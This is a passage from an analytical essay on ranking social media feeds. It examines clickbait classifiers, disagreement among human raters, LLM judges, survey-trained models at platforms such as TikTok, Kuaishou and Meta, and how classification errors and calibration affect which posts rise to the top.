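Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes You CLIC*, found the same in Croatian. They collected 2,907 headlines from 2000 to 2024 across a wide range of news sites, and five volunteers labelled each one without seeing the article. The volunteers labelled 53% of the headlines clickbait, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.53. BERTić, a model trained on South Slavic languages, reached an F1 of 0.78 after fine-tuning, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.68 with its best prompt in English. If F1 refers to the clickbait class, as it usually does, flagging every headline would score about 0.69, so GPT-4.1's result is very poor.

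The prompted models wrongly flagged factual headlines that looked sensational, such as one that began "Sensation:" and announced that Niko Kovač was Bayern's new coach. They also missed calm headlines that left out crucial information, such as one about a son on a party's list of candidates and his father on the election commission, without naming either. A model that relies on exclamation marks and capitals will make both kinds of mistake.

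New detectors still often use old data. *ClickGuard* (2026) tests its detector on three datasets from 2016 and 2017. It lists one as having 15,536 clickbait posts and 6,497 other posts. The total matches the two labelled sets from the 2017 challenge, in which clickbait was clearly the minority, so the paper may have swapped the classes. Anđelić and colleagues and *Click it or Leave it* use more varied headlines, but they draw the training and test headlines from the same pool. Neither experiment shows whether a classifier trained on one platform's headlines would still work a few years later or on another platform.

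Seznam.cz uses a classifier of this kind in its live feed. In *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*, Blahut, Koupil and colleagues describe a language model that gives each title a clickbait score from 0 to 1. They found that readers quickly left some articles with clickbait titles but stayed interested in others. A classifier that processes only titles can't tell which articles are worth reading if their titles are equally teasing.

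### Five raters and one label

A classifier's answer can differ from the label because the model misread the text or because the raters who labeled it disagreed. Stronger models misread text less often, but they can't resolve disagreements among raters.

In an invented example, an article headlined "Doctors want you to stop doing this with raw chicken" explains that washing raw chicken spreads bacteria around the kitchen. Two of five raters choose "not clickbaiting" because the headline makes the subject clear and the advice is useful. Two others choose "considerably" and one chooses "heavily" because the headline had room for the word "washing".

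The researchers have to merge the votes, and the label depends on the rule they use. On the challenge's scale, "not" counts as 0, "slightly" as 0.33, "considerably" as 0.66 and "heavily" as 1.

| Rule for merging the votes | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, with the scale reduced to two classes | 3 to 2 | Clickbait |
| Median of at least 0.5 | 0.66 | Clickbait |
| Mean of at least 0.5 | 0.46 | Not clickbait |
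| Most common rating | Tie between "not" and "considerably" | Depends on how the tie is broken |

Researchers have used the last three rules on the same tweets. *Click it or Leave it* uses the median. *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the challenge's scores, which are means. Potthast and Hagen assign classes by the most common rating and break ties with the fifth rating, so the class can depend on the order in which the workers answered.

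When three of five raters call a headline clickbait and two disagree, the merged label is the same as for a unanimous vote. The label also doesn't show how easily the result could have been different. If 60% of all possible raters would call the headline clickbait, a majority of five raters chosen at random will call it clickbait only 68% of the time and give it the opposite label the other 32%.

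This limits how well any model can score. Suppose a test has 700 headlines on which everyone agrees and 300 like the one about chicken. A model that reads all the clear headlines correctly and always chooses the likelier label for the others will match about 905 labels. It will miss the other 95 because of which raters happened to vote. If it also misread 100 of the clear headlines, it would match about 805.

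A platform can keep more of the information by training the model to predict the average rating, as the challenge did. But an average can also hide disagreement. The chicken headline averages 0.46, with its raters split between those who see no bait and those who see a lot. Three ratings of "slightly" and two of "considerably" give the same average, even though every rater sees some bait.

The platform also can't rely on the model to identify the headlines that divide people. Anđelić and colleagues compared how difficult each headline was for BERTić with how much the volunteers had disagreed about it, and found no clear relationship. The finding covers only one model and one language, but it is a good reason to keep the individual votes.

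A better guideline can reduce disagreement. Mordecki and colleagues' raters, who used a strict definition, agreed much more often, although they were also different people judging different headlines. The two people who defended the chicken headline might agree that it is clickbait under that definition and still want their clicks to count.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge scores content against a written description of quality, which the platform can change without having people relabel thousands of posts. The platform can also give the judge the whole article, or a video with its transcript, which answers much of the objection to Facebook's filter. From the full council article, the judge can tell that the headline is false, because the plan concerns one street on Sundays. It can also tell that the chicken article gives a clear answer.

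The judge can also give reasons. In their review of earlier work, Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* that such reasons don't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. But a publisher can still check a statement such as "the article mentions only one street". Nofar and colleagues instead train a separate classifier to identify the tactic a headline uses, such as exaggeration. They made their clickbait by rewriting real headlines with known tactics, which gives every headline a definite label but leaves out the ambiguous cases that divide raters.

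There is some evidence that LLMs can apply written definitions well. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions of Schwartz's 19 values, two worked examples, and the text, pictures and links of each post. They compared its scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts on a scale from 0 to 6. On average, GPT-4o's scores were 0.95 points from the mean human rating, while an individual rater's scores were 1.07 points from the mean of the other raters.

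This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the model. If half the raters give a post 0 and half give it 6, a model that outputs 3 matches the mean exactly, even though no rater gave that score. The model's small advantage therefore shows only that it can replace one rater when the goal is to estimate the average, not that it understands posts better than people do.

The performance of LLM judges also depends on how their instructions are worded. In the Croatian study, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.60 with a bare instruction in English. Adding examples raised it to 0.68, but adding a definition lowered it to 0.43, and adding a definition and a list of typical features lowered it to 0.30. With examples added, a smaller model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.69 with English instructions and 0.25 with Croatian ones.

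The definition made the results worse, perhaps because the model applied it more literally than the volunteers, who were judging headlines as readers would. If so, the F1 fell because the model and the volunteers used different standards, and the platform would have to decide which standard it wanted.

LLM classifiers may also be biased. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLMs tend to produce text reflecting Western values and left-leaning beliefs. Human raters are biased too, but a varied group's biases may partly cancel out. If a platform uses a single model to score every post, any bias in the model will skew everyone's feed in the same direction.

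The cost depends mostly on whether the platform scores each post once or once for every viewer. Suppose people upload 100 million posts a day, the judge processes 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per post, and a million tokens cost $0.10. Scoring every post once then costs $10,000 a day. If 500 million people each see 200 posts a day, scoring each post separately for each viewer costs $10 million a day, even if the platform skips the thousands of candidates that people never see. These figures are invented, and video would cost more, but with similar figures a platform has a strong reason to give each post one score for all viewers.

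Instagram already uses an LLM to score posts. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated on 29 June 2026, lists some of the main predictions used to choose which suggested posts people see. One is how informative a post is, and the only signal listed for it is "purely generated by LLM" to assess the quality of the post's content. Most of the other predictions are about what the user will do, such as open the comments or scroll to the next post, and use records of people's behaviour.

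The description doesn't define "informative", name the model or give the weight of this prediction in the ranking. Meta doesn't report how often the LLM's scores match users' opinions. The page is good evidence that a large platform uses an LLM judge in ranking, but not that the judge works. Being informative is also only one kind of quality, since someone may have opened the app for a friend's joke or a song that contains no information.

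### One post and two viewers

The diet video is still a problem because a classifier that uses only the content gives it the same score for every viewer. Suppose that 95 of every 100 viewers are healthy and the video harms the other five, who have an eating disorder. The most accurate single label is then "harmless", which is correct for 95% of viewers but wrong for everyone the platform was trying to protect.

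Content classifiers are most useful for detecting deception about the item itself. Given the full article, a strong model should be able to find many cases that Facebook's phrase filter would have missed. But the model can't determine from the text whether a bot clicked on the article or whether Ben will regret spending his evening on it.

Content classifiers can still help with personal differences if the platform uses them to describe posts instead of grading them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a post that expresses caring very strongly and gets a 6 for caring. Jeanne wants more such posts and gives caring a weight of 1, so the post scores +6 in her feed, while Jeff's weight of −1 gives it a score of −6 in his. The LLM has to label the post only once, and applying each person's weights takes little compute.

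A platform could likewise label the diet video as weight-loss advice and let people choose to see less of it. This would help someone who is recovering and wants to avoid such videos. Someone who is ill and wants to watch them would not use the setting, and neither would most healthy viewers.

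## Models trained on what users say in surveys

A content classifier gives a video the same score for two viewers, and their clicks may look the same too, even if only one of them liked it. A platform could ask them, but asking about every video would drive people away. Platforms therefore ask a small sample of people about items they have just seen, and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report on, five of the seven platforms said they were already using item-level surveys.

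### From a few answers to a score for everyone

The method has four steps:

1. The platform picks some views at random and asks the viewer about the item they have just seen.
2. It gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely answer.
3. It trains a model to predict the answer from what it knows about the viewer, the item and the viewer's behaviour.
4. It runs the model on candidate items for every user and adds the prediction to the ranking formula as one more term.

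Platforms can use the same method to predict judgements about things other than posts. Meta's *Friend bubbles enhancing social discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026) describes a model trained on yes-or-no answers from randomly chosen users to predict which friends a user feels close to in real life.

Survey questions shown at random get very few answers. Li and colleagues report that on the Chinese app Kuaishou, a question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of the questions. At those rates, someone who watches 200 videos a day sees about one question a day and answers at most about seven a year. The model has to estimate their opinion of the rest of that year's 73,000 videos from their behaviour and from the answers of similar viewers.

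People who answer also differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform sends its survey to 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Of the heavy users, 100 answer and 70 of those are satisfied. Of the light users, 20 answer and 8 of those are satisfied. Overall, 78 of the 120 answers are positive, or 65%. But if the people who answered are typical of their groups, 70% of heavy users and 40% of light users are satisfied, or 55% of all 2,000 users.

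The platform can correct this by weighting each answer by 1 divided by the probability of answering. One heavy user in 10 answered, so each of their answers counts as 10. One light user in 50 answered, so each of theirs counts as 50:

(70 × 10 + 8 × 50) / 2,000 = 55%

The estimate is now less stable, because 20 people represent 1,000 and a single changed answer moves the result by 2.5 percentage points. Weighting also corrects only for differences that the platform can observe. If light users who hated a video are especially likely to swipe the question away, the 20 who answered aren't typical light users, and weighting their answers can't make up for the missing complaints.

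TikTok uses this correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok asks some viewers whether they liked a video and others whether it is suitable for the platform. Viewers who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then choose a reason. One model predicts these answers. Another predicts whether a viewer will answer, using details such as how many surveys they have answered before, and its predictions supply the weights.

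The researchers measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen example of what it is meant to detect higher than a randomly chosen example of anything else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. For predicting the answer "I don't like it", the correction raised AUC from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of respondents whom TikTok considered least likely to answer, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.855.

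However, once the researchers had improved the model's design in other ways, the correction helped much less, raising AUC only from 0.7720 to 0.7722. They also tested the improved model on likes, shares and favourites, which they could observe even for people who had never answered a survey. There, the correction raised a similar score from 0.712 to 0.717. The correction seems to help, but by less than its best figures suggest. Even the most reluctant quarter did answer, so nobody could check the model directly against the opinions of people who never do.

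A model trained on both survey answers and behavioural data can also ignore the answers. By Kuaishou's figures, it would process over 10,000 views for every answer, so it could fit the data very well by learning from the views alone. Li and colleagues therefore train a small separate branch of the ranking model on the answers alone, and prevent this training from altering the main part of the model. They then train the main model on pairs of videos to rank the one with the better survey answer higher, using the branch's scores as a reference. This technique, direct preference optimisation, comes from the training of large language models.

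In a seven-day test of the system in two settings on the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. These gains are modest, and the survey can't show whether people also skipped fewer videos right away, because Kuaishou doesn't ask about videos skipped that quickly.

### Meta's interest model

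In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which helps rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day, Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then reduces them to two classes, in effect "match" and "no match". Meta found in its research that whether a video matches someone's interests depends on its audio, production style and mood as well as its topic.

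UTIS is a small layer on top of the main ranking model. It takes the main model's predictions of what the viewer will do, along with other information about the viewer's behaviour and the video, and learns which combinations go with a positive survey answer. Because the main model has learned from far more data than any survey could supply, UTIS can work with thousands of answers a day.

Meta compared UTIS with its previous rule for identifying people's interests. The first three rows of the table are Meta's figures, and the rest follow from them.

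| | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Matches flagged, per 1,000 videos | 178 | 260 |
| Other videos flagged by mistake | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Of every 100 videos that UTIS flags as matching a viewer's interests, about 63 match by the viewer's own account. With the old rule, 48 matched.

UTIS is a large improvement over the old rule, but the old rule barely worked. Meta's figures imply that about 39% of all the videos were matches, so picking videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, not much worse than the old rule's. Always predicting no match would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

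The 37 mistakes aren't necessarily bad videos. Meta doesn't give the cut-off between a match and a non-match. If it lies between 3 and 4, the mistakes include videos rated 3, the middle of the scale, by viewers who may have been fairly content.

Social Media Today, a trade publication, reported that the match between recommendations and users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. The first figure is the old rule's precision and the second is the new model's accuracy, so the difference between them doesn't measure improvement. Precision rose by about 15 percentage points and accuracy by 12.

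Meta then used UTIS in ranking, giving a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demoting those with low predicted interest. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of the platform's integrity rules fell by 0.34%. If the 5.4% rise is relative and 39% of ratings were high to begin with, about 41% were high afterwards.

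A model trained to predict survey answers should improve survey answers, so the better ratings mainly confirm that it worked as intended. The rise in engagement is more informative because it shows that Meta didn't have to give up engagement overall to get better ratings. Meta says that people also saw more high-quality niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. It reports better retention too, but gives no figure and doesn't say how long the test lasted.

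Meta also uses UTIS earlier, when it selects candidate videos. It rebuilds each user's interest profile from UTIS predictions and trains its retrieval models to match those predictions. Otherwise, the final ranking could only reorder candidates retrieved using the old signals, which might not include a chess fan's ideal video.

### Asking whether people will come back

Other researchers at Meta tried a question about the future. In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for a 2026 conference on social media research, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions about a video the viewer had just been offered. They ran each survey separately on a large, unnamed platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025.

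| Survey | What viewers answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retentive Relevance | How likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like this | 63,708 |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 |

The questions appeared at random, whether the viewer had watched or skipped the video, which avoids the gap in Kuaishou's survey. The researchers had first asked eight Americans to think aloud while answering the question about returning, and seven could reliably tell it apart from the other two. Eight people are enough to catch an obvious misunderstanding, but not to establish how people in 18 countries would interpret the question.

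Users' answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about whether a video was worth their time, and 0.58 with their answers about interest. Both figures are based on users' average answers for each type of content. Averaging removes some of the noise, so the figures probably overstate the correlation between answers about a single video.

The relationship also varied with the content. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, the question about returning was closer to "worth your time" (0.69) than to interest (0.55). For videos about celebrities, technology and fashion, it was closer to interest (0.65) than to "worth your time" (0.51). This makes sense if people come back for repair tutorials because the tutorials are useful and for celebrity news because they like the celebrity.

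The researchers also measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are unrelated. It was below 0.15 between the question about returning and every engagement signal, so they concluded that the survey captures something that engagement doesn't. These low values are weaker evidence than they may seem. If only one viewer in 100 shares a video, the mutual information between sharing and a survey answer can't exceed 0.056 (using natural logarithms), even if everyone who shares gives one answer and everyone else gives another. Mutual information would also be zero if people tapped survey answers at random.

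A better test is whether the answers predict anything. The researchers built a model to predict whether someone would come back to watch videos the next day. It first used 28 days of engagement, the person's activity that day, their reaction to the video, its subject and some demographic data. The researchers then added the survey answers, one question at a time. "Low-signal users" are people with little recorded history.

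| Evidence given to the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Plus Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Plus Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus Interest Matching | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, a gain of five percentage points, which is a lot from one tap. But asking people whether they will return is an obvious way to predict whether they will, and they may know things that aren't in the log, such as a holiday starting tomorrow. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" even after a dull video. That answer reflects the person's habit rather than the video, so it can improve the prediction without being a better measure of the video's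 worth.

To use the survey in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained another model to predict whether a given user would answer positively about a given video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. They dropped neutral answers from the training data because including them lowered AUC by 2.3%.

Leaving out neutral answers makes the ranking model's precision harder to interpret, though it doesn't affect the 83% in the table, which comes from the model of next-day return. The researchers boosted only videos that scored above a threshold at which 80% of the model's positive predictions were correct. Suppose 1,000 viewers give 400 positive, 300 neutral and 300 negative answers, and the model flags 240 of the positive cases and 60 of the negative ones as positive. Without the neutral cases, its precision is 240 out of 300, or 80%. On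 a live feed, the model also has to score videos for which viewers would have given a neutral answer. If it flags 120 of those, its precision falls to 240 out of 420, or 57%.

Dropping neutral answers from the training data is a reasonable way to teach a model to distinguish videos people want from videos they don't. But a test without neutral answers is easier than the model's actual task, because it includes only people with a clear opinion. The reported 80% is inflated for this reason only if the researchers also dropped neutral answers from the data they used to set the threshold, and they don't say whether they did.

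The researchers then tested the new ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three extra sessions for every 10,000, with a margin of error of 0.026. Complaints changed much more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Likes rose by 0.17%. On this evidence, the model is much better at removing videos that people object to than at bringing people back.

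In the abstract of an October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues criticised engagement signals for failing to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The conference version fits the evidence better. In it, they refer instead to future return to the platform, and acknowledge that next-day predictions and a 14-day test don't establish longer-run value for users.

### The same question with two results

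The Interest Matching question, which has the same wording as the one Meta uses to train UTIS, did not significantly improve the prediction of next-day return. Meta nevertheless says that UTIS improved retention. Both can be true, because a question that doesn't help predict who will return may still help change what people see in ways that make them more likely to return.

Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether a person's answer about one video helps predict whether they come back. Meta changed the ranking of all the videos people saw and compared how many came back. Suppose that about 70% of people return the next day, and that one well-matched video raises a person's chance of returning by 0.1 percentage points. Among 58,872 people, the return rates of those who reported a match and those who didn't would typically differ by about 0.4 points by chance, which would hide the effect. In a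 test with five million people in each group, chance differences would be about 0.03 points. The effect would also be larger, because the new ranking would improve many videos for each person rather than one.

The model of next-day return may also have contained most of the relevant information already. It included whether the viewer liked, shared or skipped the video, and these actions are related to interest. UTIS may have improved retention in some other way, for example by reducing the number of generic popular videos. Since Meta gives no figure for UTIS's gain in retention, it could be as small as the 0.030% in the 14-day test.

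Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. The results depended on the wording, the period, and whether the platforms counted views or sessions.

A platform that chooses the survey question whose answers best predict whether users return will tend to choose a question about returning. The answers help forecast visits, but they don't establish that the visits are worth making. A user may truthfully say he will be back tomorrow while wishing he wouldn't be.

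### How closely predictions match answers

One platform at the workshop reported that its survey models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though better results were possible in some cases. If half the answers were positive and the model predicted a positive answer half the time, a correlation of 0.2 would mean it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Meta's figures imply a correlation of about 0.41 for UTIS and 0.14 for the rule it replaced. UTIS therefore seems better than typical, but the comparison is rough because the platforms may have asked different questions and grouped the answers differently.

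A weak prediction can still improve a feed, because the platform chooses a few items from thousands. Suppose that answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, that both answers and predictions follow a bell curve, and that the platform shows only the 10% of videos with the highest predictions. If the correlation between predictions and answers is 0.2, the average answer would rise by about a third of a point. People would like their feeds somewhat more, but the platform still wouldn't know much about what a given person thinks of a given video.

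Some of the error may come from the answers rather than the model. Suppose a platform asks people about the same video on two different days, and the two sets of answers correlate at only 0.5. Even a model that predicted everyone's settled opinion perfectly would then correlate at only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with a single day's answers. A model that correlated at 0.28 with settled opinions would correlate at only 0.2 with those answers. A platform therefore has to ask some people the same question twice to find out how much of the error a better model could remove.

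The average also hides differences between users and topics. Several platforms found that the same survey model performed differently for different users or kinds of content, such as cats and politics. They suggested that a platform might need to collect more survey answers where its model does badly.

### Wording, scales and careless answers

A model that predicts survey answers perfectly is still limited by how useful those answers are. Participants in the workshop had often found that people gave quite different answers when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. The same was true of asking whether they liked a post and whether it was "good for the world". Someone who enjoys a celebrity item but considers it worthless can sincerely answer yes to the first of these questions and no to the second. Models trained on the two sets of answers would each learn something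 true about this person but would rank the item differently.

Since the wording matters so much, a platform can try out different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial demotion, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, the answers are still users' own opinions, but they are weaker evidence that users wanted Facebook to demote the posts they rated poorly.

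Answers also tend to cluster at the top of the scale. Several participants said it was hard to get anything other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so a mildly amusing video and one the viewer remembers for years may get the same answer. YouTube has used a scale with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This distinguishes degrees of approval better, but it groups viewers who were bored by a video with those who were appalled by it. Distinguishing degrees of dislike may be more useful for filtering out bad clicks.

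Some people tap an answer without thinking, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of TikTok's model. If 90% of viewers are satisfied with one video and 50% with another, but 30% of those who answer choose "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" at random, the measured figures are 78% and 50%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 28, but the videos are still ranked correctly. Careless answers are a bigger problem when they are more common for some videos than for others, for example if people rush through the question to see the second part of a story.

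### Whether rank affects the answers

Surveys would also be less useful if the feed influenced the answers, for example because people assume that the top post must be relevant to them. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, tested this on 585 American Reddit users. They took screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts and rotated each set of ten, so that different people saw the same post at different ranks. Participants chose one to three posts in each set that they would like to read more about. They then rated six of the posts for personal relevance, quality and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading.

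A post's rank in the feed strongly affected whether people chose it. The odds were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the feed than at the top. Across the experiment, participants chose the top post 628 times and the bottom one 426 times, although only 27 people said that position had influenced them. But rank had no statistically significant effect on any of the three ratings.

This is encouraging for surveys, although the setting was artificial. Participants rated posts they had seen only in a screenshot, all from the top ten of a feed of popular posts. The study could also have missed a small effect. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people's trust in search results does depend on rank, so the finding may not apply everywhere.

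### What a flawed sample can still correct

Cunningham and colleagues consider wider use of item-level surveys and better quality scores the two most promising near-term strategies. Surveys can be useful even when the answers are imperfect, because behaviour is also biased, and collecting more behavioural data often won't reveal those biases.

The Reddit experiment provides an example. Suppose two posts are equally good, but the one at the top of the feed gets 628 clicks and the one at the bottom gets 426. A platform that assumes clicks measure how attractive a post is will conclude that the top post is almost 50% more attractive and keep it there, and the next day's clicks will seem to confirm this. If randomly chosen viewers give both posts the same ratings, the platform has evidence that the difference came from their positions. It could also learn this by shuffling the feed, but only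 if it already suspected that position was the problem.

Random survey questions also reach people who would otherwise give no feedback. Someone who scrolls past ten angry political posts without reacting adds nothing to the count of likes or complaints. A survey gives that person a chance to give an opinion, even if most people like them ignore it. The platform has to choose its sample carefully, though. Picking views at random makes someone who watches 500 videos a day 50 times as likely to get a question as someone who watches 10, while picking users at random gives both the same chance.

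Some survey errors cancel out when a platform compares two versions of its feed. In the example with heavy and light users, nonresponse raised measured satisfaction from 55% to 65%. If nonresponse inflates the figure by the same amount for both versions, the difference between them is still correct. The comparison is misleading if the new version also changes who answers, for instance by making dissatisfied people less likely to respond.

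Surveys are less useful for telling Ana from Ben, because other people's answers can't separate two users with identical logs. The platform would have to use Ana's and Ben's own earlier answers. Suppose Ana is satisfied with nine videos in ten and Ben with one in ten. Three dissatisfied answers in a row are then 729 times as likely to come from Ben as from Ana, if the answers are independent. At Kuaishou's rates, the platform would need about five months to collect three answers.

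## How classification errors carry into the ranking

A survey model or content classifier can do well on a test and still make a feed worse. How much harm its errors cause depends largely on how common bad clicks are and how the platform uses the predictions.

### When bad clicks are rare

Suppose 2% of 1,000,000 clicks are bad. A classifier catches 90% of the bad clicks and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The table compares these results with the same classifier's results if 20% of the clicks were bad.

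| | 2% of clicks are bad | 20% of clicks are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad clicks | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Bad clicks flagged | 18,000 | 180,000 |
| Good clicks flagged | 49,000 | 40,000 |
| Precision | 27% | 82% |
| Clicks sorted correctly | 94.9% | 94.0% |

When bad clicks are rare, nearly three in four of the clicks the classifier flags are good. This problem can't be seen from accuracy, which is slightly higher in the column where bad clicks are rare. To reach 80% precision in that column while still catching 18,000 bad clicks, the classifier could flag at most 4,500 good ones, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.5%.

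Counting flags is also a poor way to measure the problem. In the first column, it would suggest that 6.7% of clicks are bad, more than three times the true share. If the platform then halved the number of bad clicks, the flags would fall by only 13%, from 67,000 to 58,500, because most of them were false alarms. A platform that knows both error rates can correct for this:

(6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

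But if the false-alarm rate were really 5.5%, the same 67,000 flags would mean that only 1.4% of clicks were bad. When bad clicks are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimate of how many there are.

### How sure to be before demoting a post

Whether a precision of 27% is good enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a post is bad, c_false the cost of demoting a good post and c_missed the cost of leaving a bad one where it is. Demoting the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × c_missed. Demotion is therefore cheaper when

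p > c_false / (c_false + c_missed)

If missing a bad post does three times as much harm as demoting a good one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. To apply this to the first column, suppose that each click was on a different post and that the platform demotes every post it flags. A missed post counts as 3 units of harm and a wrongly demoted post as 1. Without the filter, 20,000 missed posts add up to 60,000 units. With it, 2,000 missed posts add 6,000 and 49,000 wrongly demoted posts add 49,000, for a total of 55,000. The filter is just worth having, even though most of its flags are wrong. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, at 1 unit each, the filter would raise the total from 20,000 to 51,000.

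The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 30% of the posts with a predicted probability of 0.3 are bad. Someone also has to choose the costs. A publisher that loses half its readers to a false alarm will set c_false much higher than a reader who sees a different article instead.

Bakhshi and colleagues set their thresholds by precision rather than by the harm each kind of error does. Their model estimates the chance of a positive survey answer. If the estimate is above 0.76, where 80% of positive predictions are correct, the ranking adds a fixed bonus to the video's score. If it is below 0.38, where the researchers aimed for 60% precision, the ranking subtracts an amount proportional to the shortfall. Videos in between keep their original score.

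By the cost formula, boosting only above 0.76 makes sense if a wrong boost is about three times as bad as a missed one. Demoting below 0.38, where the chance of a negative answer is above 62%, makes sense if a wrong demotion is about 1.6 times as bad as a missed one. The ranking demotes on weaker evidence than it boosts, which is reasonable because the demotion starts small. A video at 0.37 loses only a thirtieth as much as one at 0.08, so a mistake near the threshold has little effect. The bonus applies in full above its threshold, so a video at 0.77 gets all of it and one at 0.75 gets none.

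Classification errors do less harm under a graded penalty than under removal, because a graded penalty falls hardest on the posts most likely to be bad. Suppose the 67,000 flagged posts include 16,000 with a 75% chance of being bad and 51,000 with a 12% chance. Removing them all gets rid of 18,000 bad posts and 49,000 good ones. Reducing views of the first group by 90% and of the second by 10% gets about 63% of the benefit of removal and does about 17% of the harm to good posts. A uniformly milder penalty would not have this advantage, because it would reduce the benefit and the harm by the same proportion.

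The other terms in the ranking formula can make up for a small penalty. If a good post led a viewer's ranking by 0.10, it still comes first after wrongly losing 0.03. Removal, by contrast, hides the post from everyone and cuts off the likes and survey answers that could have revealed the mistake.

This leniency applies to harmful posts too. A small penalty may leave the diet video at the top of the feed for the viewer with an eating disorder. A page full of malware shouldn't stay available, even to the people most eager to visit it.

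### Why mistakes collect at the top

A feed shows the posts with the highest scores. A post can have a high score because it is good or because the model overestimated it, so overestimates are more common among the posts shown than among all the posts scored.

*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) shows how choosing the highest prediction favours overestimates, using two adverts that each have a true click rate of 50%. For each one, a model is equally likely to predict 60% or 40%, so its predictions are right on average. The system shows the advert with the higher prediction. Three times out of four, at least one prediction is 60%, so the average prediction for the chosen advert is 55%. With ten adverts instead of two, the chosen prediction would almost always be 60%, although the true rate would still be 50%.

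The researchers also tested a recommendation model released by Meta on a public set of advertising data. The model overestimated clicks by 3.2% among the 2% of adverts with the highest predictions, and by 3.9% among the top 10%. Selection may not explain all of the overestimate, because the researchers had given the test data a lower share of clicks than the training data to imitate a real pool of candidates. Standard methods of correcting the predictions left an error of roughly 2%.

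Fan and colleagues' method trains the model twice, measures how much the two versions disagree, and uses that to decide how far to move every prediction towards the average. This brought the error close to zero. It doesn't change the order of the adverts, so it helps to set a fair price but not to choose a better advert. But in a feed that adds several predictions together, moving the noisiest one towards its average could change the order.

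An overestimate of 3% or 4% is small, but this model had learned from millions of examples. Survey models have far less data. With the correlation of about 0.2 that one platform reported to Cunningham and colleagues, a simple linear model gives

expected answer = 0.2 × predicted score

where both are in standard deviations above the average. A post whose predicted score is 3 standard deviations above average will get an answer only 0.6 above average. If both follow a bell curve, about 27% of such posts will get a below-average answer. With a correlation of 0.41, which is what Meta's figures imply for UTIS, the expected answer is 1.2 above average and only about 9% fall below it.

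Part of the shortfall comes from noise in single answers, which lowers the measured correlation:

correlation with one answer = correlation with settled opinion × √(correlation between repeated answers)

In the earlier example, where repeated answers correlated at 0.5, correcting for noise raised the model's correlation from 0.2 to 0.28, so the post at 3 standard deviations would be about 0.85 above average in settled opinion instead of 0.6. But a model with a true correlation of 0.8 would appear to have one of 0.2 only if repeated answers correlated at about 0.06, which would mean people were answering almost at random. A measured correlation of 0.2 therefore probably reflects a weak model as well as noisy answers.

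Ranking by clicks also moves the clickbait that a filter misses toward the top of the feed. The clickbait filter in the first example of precision and recall left 920 posts unflagged, 40 of them clickbait. If 25% of those 40 reach the top of someone's feed because they attract clicks, but only 5% of the honest posts do, the top contains 10 clickbait posts and 44 honest ones. Clickbait then makes up 19% of the posts that person sees first, compared with 4% of all the posts that pass the filter.

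### When engagement and quality pull apart

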